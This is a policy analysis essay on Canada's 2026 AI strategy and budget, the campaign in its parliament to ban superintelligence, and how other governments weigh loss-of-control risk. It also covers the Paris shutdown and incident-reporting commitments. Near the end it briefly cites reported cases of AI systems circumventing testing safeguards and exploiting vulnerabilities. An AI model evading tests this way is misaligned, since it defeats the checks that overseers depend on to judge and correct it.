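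The strategy's first chapter, on protecting Canadians, covers deepfakes, election interference, biased decisions about jobs and loans, and the theft of personal data. The strategy comes closest to frontier risk when it promises to work with frontier companies and other countries to protect Canadians from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". That phrase clearly covers a hostile government using AI to attack a power station, and it might cover a system that nobody could switch off. But the government does not name superintelligence or loss of control as risks, and it proposes no limit on what anyone may build.

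The budget gives a better idea of its priorities than the list of risks does.

| Purpose | Millions of Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing power for small and medium-sized firms | 700 |
| Growth fund for AI companies | 500 |
| Regional programmes for adopting and selling AI | 500 |
| Financing for smaller firms that adopt AI | 500 |
| AI projects to improve health | 200 |
| Turning research at the national AI institutes into businesses | 130 |
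| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| Helping artists and other creators use AI | 50 |

The first four items total 44 times the safety institute's C$50 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because testing a model costs far less than equipping thousands of firms. The institute can hire good people and run serious tests with that money, but its role is limited to tracking risks, doing research and evaluating models. The strategy does not give it the power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

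Canada and Germany have jointly promised LawZero several times more money to build a safer kind of AI than Canada is giving the institute to check other developers' AI. That money may be well spent if LawZero succeeds. In the meantime, a government deciding whether to let its hospitals use a new American model would learn more from the institute.

### Sovereignty and champions

Canada's strategy gives much more weight to foreign dependence than to loss of control. Sovereign AI means AI capacity that a state controls and that no foreign government or company can withdraw. The Canadian government wants the underlying infrastructure to run under Canadian law, not on platforms that a foreign government could restrict "at the discretion" of its own officials. Eight days after Canada published the strategy, the US government cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5.

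The plan would only partly solve that problem. The government cites an estimate that Canadian businesses may need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. The sovereign data centers it is negotiating would supply 0.85 gigawatts by then, or about 15%, and might later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. Foreign companies would provide much of the rest. The government welcomes them wherever they bring "clear benefits for Canadians", and a frontier training run in Canada might well meet that condition.

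Sovereign data centers also need AI models to run. The strategy describes Canada as home to one of the world's few frontier model companies, meaning Cohere, a Toronto firm that sells language models to businesses and governments. This uses "frontier" loosely, since none of the top-ranked models is Canadian. The new growth fund could buy shares in companies like Cohere, and the state would be a major customer.

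All of this could continue under a ban on superintelligence alone. A ban on all frontier development would conflict with the government's explicit aim to "back Canadian ambition at the frontier of AI itself". The strategy is therefore much less of an obstacle to a commitment to the narrower ban than it looks. The text omits that commitment but does not reject it.

### Fear as an obstacle to adoption

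The strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, a sign that ordinary people share the researchers' fears. Canadians are almost evenly divided on whether AI is good for society, with 34% calling it good and 36% harmful.

These figures appear in a passage about why so few businesses use AI, not in the chapter on protecting Canadians. The passage concludes that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints", so the government treats the fear mainly as a reason people are slow to adopt AI and proposes training as the remedy.

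Low AI literacy can explain only part of the public's fear of AI. Only 24% of Canadians have had any AI training, and people often fear what they do not understand. But Hinton and Bengio, whom the same document celebrates as founders of the field, understand AI well and are also worried. Training that covered the security incidents of 2026 might even make some people more worried.

The poll is also a weak guide to what Canadians want the government to do. The strategy does not reproduce the question behind the 50% figure. "A threat to humanity" could mean extinction to one person and mass unemployment to another, and someone can fear a technology but still want their own country to have it. To find out whether Canadians would support non-pursuit, a pollster would have to describe the commitment and say whether it would also bind other countries. Support might well fall if people heard that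 China would keep pursuing frontier AI.

### The parliamentarians who want a prohibition

ControlAI launched its Canadian campaign in June, the month the strategy appeared. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" system for prohibiting superintelligence, and to treat protection from its development, "at home and abroad", as a national security priority.

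Nine MPs and four senators are listed by name. They include the Liberals Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, both former environment ministers, and four Conservative MPs. Martin Champoux signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025, bringing the total to roughly 30 of the 343 members of the House of Commons. The group is unusually mixed, since the Bloc wants Quebec to leave Canada and the Conservatives generally want less regulation.

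The statement is milder than Leahy's evidence six months earlier. It still calls for an international ban but does not explicitly ask Canada to ban development at home regardless of what other countries do. An MP could sign it and still vote against a Canadian version of Sobel's bill. The milder wording probably made signatures easier to collect, and it avoids Hardy's objection. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for a treaty, not for a unilateral commitment.

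### September 2026

Researchers had been warning governments about AI's risks for more than three years, with limited results. Over the same period, many governments turned towards the economic benefits of AI, and the warnings largely faded from the news (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). In 2025, Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. People inside AI companies later began to speak up about the risks.

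In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted permanent independent evaluators inside the major companies, shared safety standards across the industry and international cooperation, according to Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right".

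Pacing frontier AI development is very different from forgoing it. All three men intend to keep building, and none promised to stay below any level of capability. But they had publicly conceded that development was going too fast, which made it harder for politicians to dismiss the concern as one held only by outsiders.

Solomon first responded that solutions existed and that the government was following events at Anthropic (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026)). A week later, at a conference in Montreal, he was asked directly whether AI posed an existential risk. He replied, "We take all the risks seriously," and pointed to the C$50 million for the safety institute. Ministers often avoid such questions, and his answer doesn't commit the government to anything. If he had said yes, he would have been asked why Canada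 was buying shares in AI companies.

The prime minister, Mark Carney, went further that week by proposing a global "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20 countries set up the financial board in 2009, after the banking crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It watches for dangers to the financial system and agrees standards, which its members put into their own laws, but it cannot compel any country to act.

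A board like that could be useful for AI. The financial board identifies the banks whose failure would cause the most widespread harm, and regulators make those banks hold more capital. An AI board could pick out the most dangerous developers for stricter rules. But the financial board exists to make banking safer, not to keep anyone out of it, and governments created it only after the crash. It also corrects mistakes between crises, which would be of little help if the first serious AI failure left no chance to recover.

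Canada has pressed the idea since. On 23 September, Solomon said the country was "advocating alongside our partners" on safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). In November, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, 2026, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*). By 3 December, Solomon was telling reporters that the world needed a global tech stability board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

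Canada's June strategy was mostly about getting people to use AI, but by December the same minister was calling AI safety urgent. Canada changed its diplomacy, but the government has not announced any new limit on developers at home.

### Critics from both sides

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, thinks the debate has become too alarmist. On a panel with Solomon in Montreal, Gomez said that a 10% chance of extinction is "not a mathematical result" and that such figures mislead the public. Gomez also called it a red flag that Amodei had asked the US government to relax competition law so that companies could work together on safety. Gomez believed a few Silicon Valley companies were trying to write the rules and shut out later competitors.

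France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, similarly complained that calls to slow down serve the interests of the American companies already leading the field.

Both have something to protect, since Cohere is one of Canada's chosen champions and France has Mistral. Their suspicion makes more sense for some measures than for others. A slowdown by only the leaders would make it easier for Cohere and Mistral to catch up, whereas expensive standards for every developer would be hardest for smaller firms to meet. Gomez's worry is therefore a good reason to apply the heaviest rules only to the most capable models, but not much of a reason to leave those models unregulated.

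Other critics think governments are doing far too little. The witnesses from Conjecture told the ethics committee that it was time to act, not only to measure. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris in November lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The published text largely supports CeSIA's account. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Including internal use matters because several of the year's incidents happened during internal tests. But developers did not agree on what would require a shutdown. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both groups promised to share information about serious incidents. There are no penalties for breaking any of these promises.

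The declaration gained support and a little substance after it first appeared. The Prime Minister of Canada originally listed six signatory governments. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also adds "verification" to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results, and no agreement to limit AI could work without verification.

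### The United States

President Trump first responded to Amodei by denying the danger. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote, dismissing the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". At the United Nations, the United States likewise rejected any push to regulate AI (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)).

Trump's position then softened a little. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

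The US government has intervened more forcefully on frontier risk than any of the governments that signed in Paris, through its June restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It decided case by case who could use a finished model. These powers would be useful for enforcing a limit on development if a later president wanted one.

The companies' plan to slow down voluntarily also needs some help from the Trump administration, though Trump has called the danger a hoax. Competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law, which is why Amodei wanted the government to relax it.

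The companies have at times asked for more than governments were prepared to impose. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). If taken seriously, this standard would forbid superintelligence for now, which is close to Bengio's position. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Executives risk little by asking for rules that no government seems likely to adopt, but legislators could still quote Altman's words back to OpenAI.

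### Britain and the European Union

The British government accepts more of the argument from danger than the American government does. Burnham has warned publicly about AI that can build itself, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after their release. But ministers have refused to support Sobel's ban. They also want Britain to have more AI of its own, and in 2025 set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to spend. A state can sensibly invest in AI and inspect it, just as governments own airlines and inspect aircraft, but larger investments give it more to lose if its inspectors find problems.

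The European Union has put more into law. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this group. An official code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, lists loss of control as one of those risks. Under the code, a developer should go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

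This is the closest of the measures described here to a general limit on development. It still falls well short of non-pursuit, because the developer decides what counts as acceptable, subject to review by the EU's AI Office. An optimistic company could build a superintelligence without breaking its own rules. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen seems to prefer working with the companies to imposing a limit. In September she planned to invite the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to pace frontier development.

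### China and India

Although Chinese experts are suspicious of "pacing the frontier", the Chinese government acknowledges the danger. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk of AI. Companies must also pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, though officials have used the assessments mainly to control what chatbots say.

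China's main AI policy, the AI Plus plan of August 2025, focuses on use, with targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This fits the evidence that Beijing is not yet directing a race to superintelligence, but it doesn't rule one out, because a country can spread today's AI while also pushing for more advanced systems.

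Carney raised AI with Xi Jinping on 17 November and reportedly suggested ways to monitor it and share lessons from incidents. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account of the meeting includes no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The next day, at a summit in Shenzhen, Carney spoke of risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. These risks are easier to raise with China than superintelligence, because a country can agree that they matter without giving anything up.

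India's national guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as one of their seven principles. A government with that principle could still renounce superintelligence, especially if it had no superintelligence project to shut down, but it would need a strong reason to do so before other countries did.

### What governments have accepted

| | The danger | Monitoring | A limit on development |
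|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signs statements that name loss of control, but its AI minister avoids the question of extinction | A safety institute | None |
| Britain | The prime minister warns of AI that builds itself | A well-established testing institute | None, and ministers reject a ban |
| United States | The president calls fears of a takeover a hoax | Some testing for security risks | None in general, though it has blocked access to particular models |
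| China | An official framework includes loss of control | Checks before public release, mainly of content | None on superintelligence |
| European Union | A code of practice includes loss of control | A legal duty on developers | Developers apply their own standard of acceptable risk |

Moving from monitoring to limits is difficult because a limit could force a government to choose between reducing risk and promoting its AI industry. A government can fund a testing institute while promoting the industry, and the institute may even help by making customers more confident. A middle power that renounced only superintelligence would lose little economically today, so economics alone does not explain why none has done so. Ministers may doubt that the danger is real, or they may see no point in a ban that the leading countries would ignore.

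Governments seem to respond more to events than to arguments. Finland's president opened September's joint statement with recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. Governments could cite these cases without settling any dispute about superintelligence. But such incidents naturally lead to requests for better testing and faster reporting, which is what the signatories asked for. To justify a ban, a minister would still have to argue from a danger that nobody has seen.
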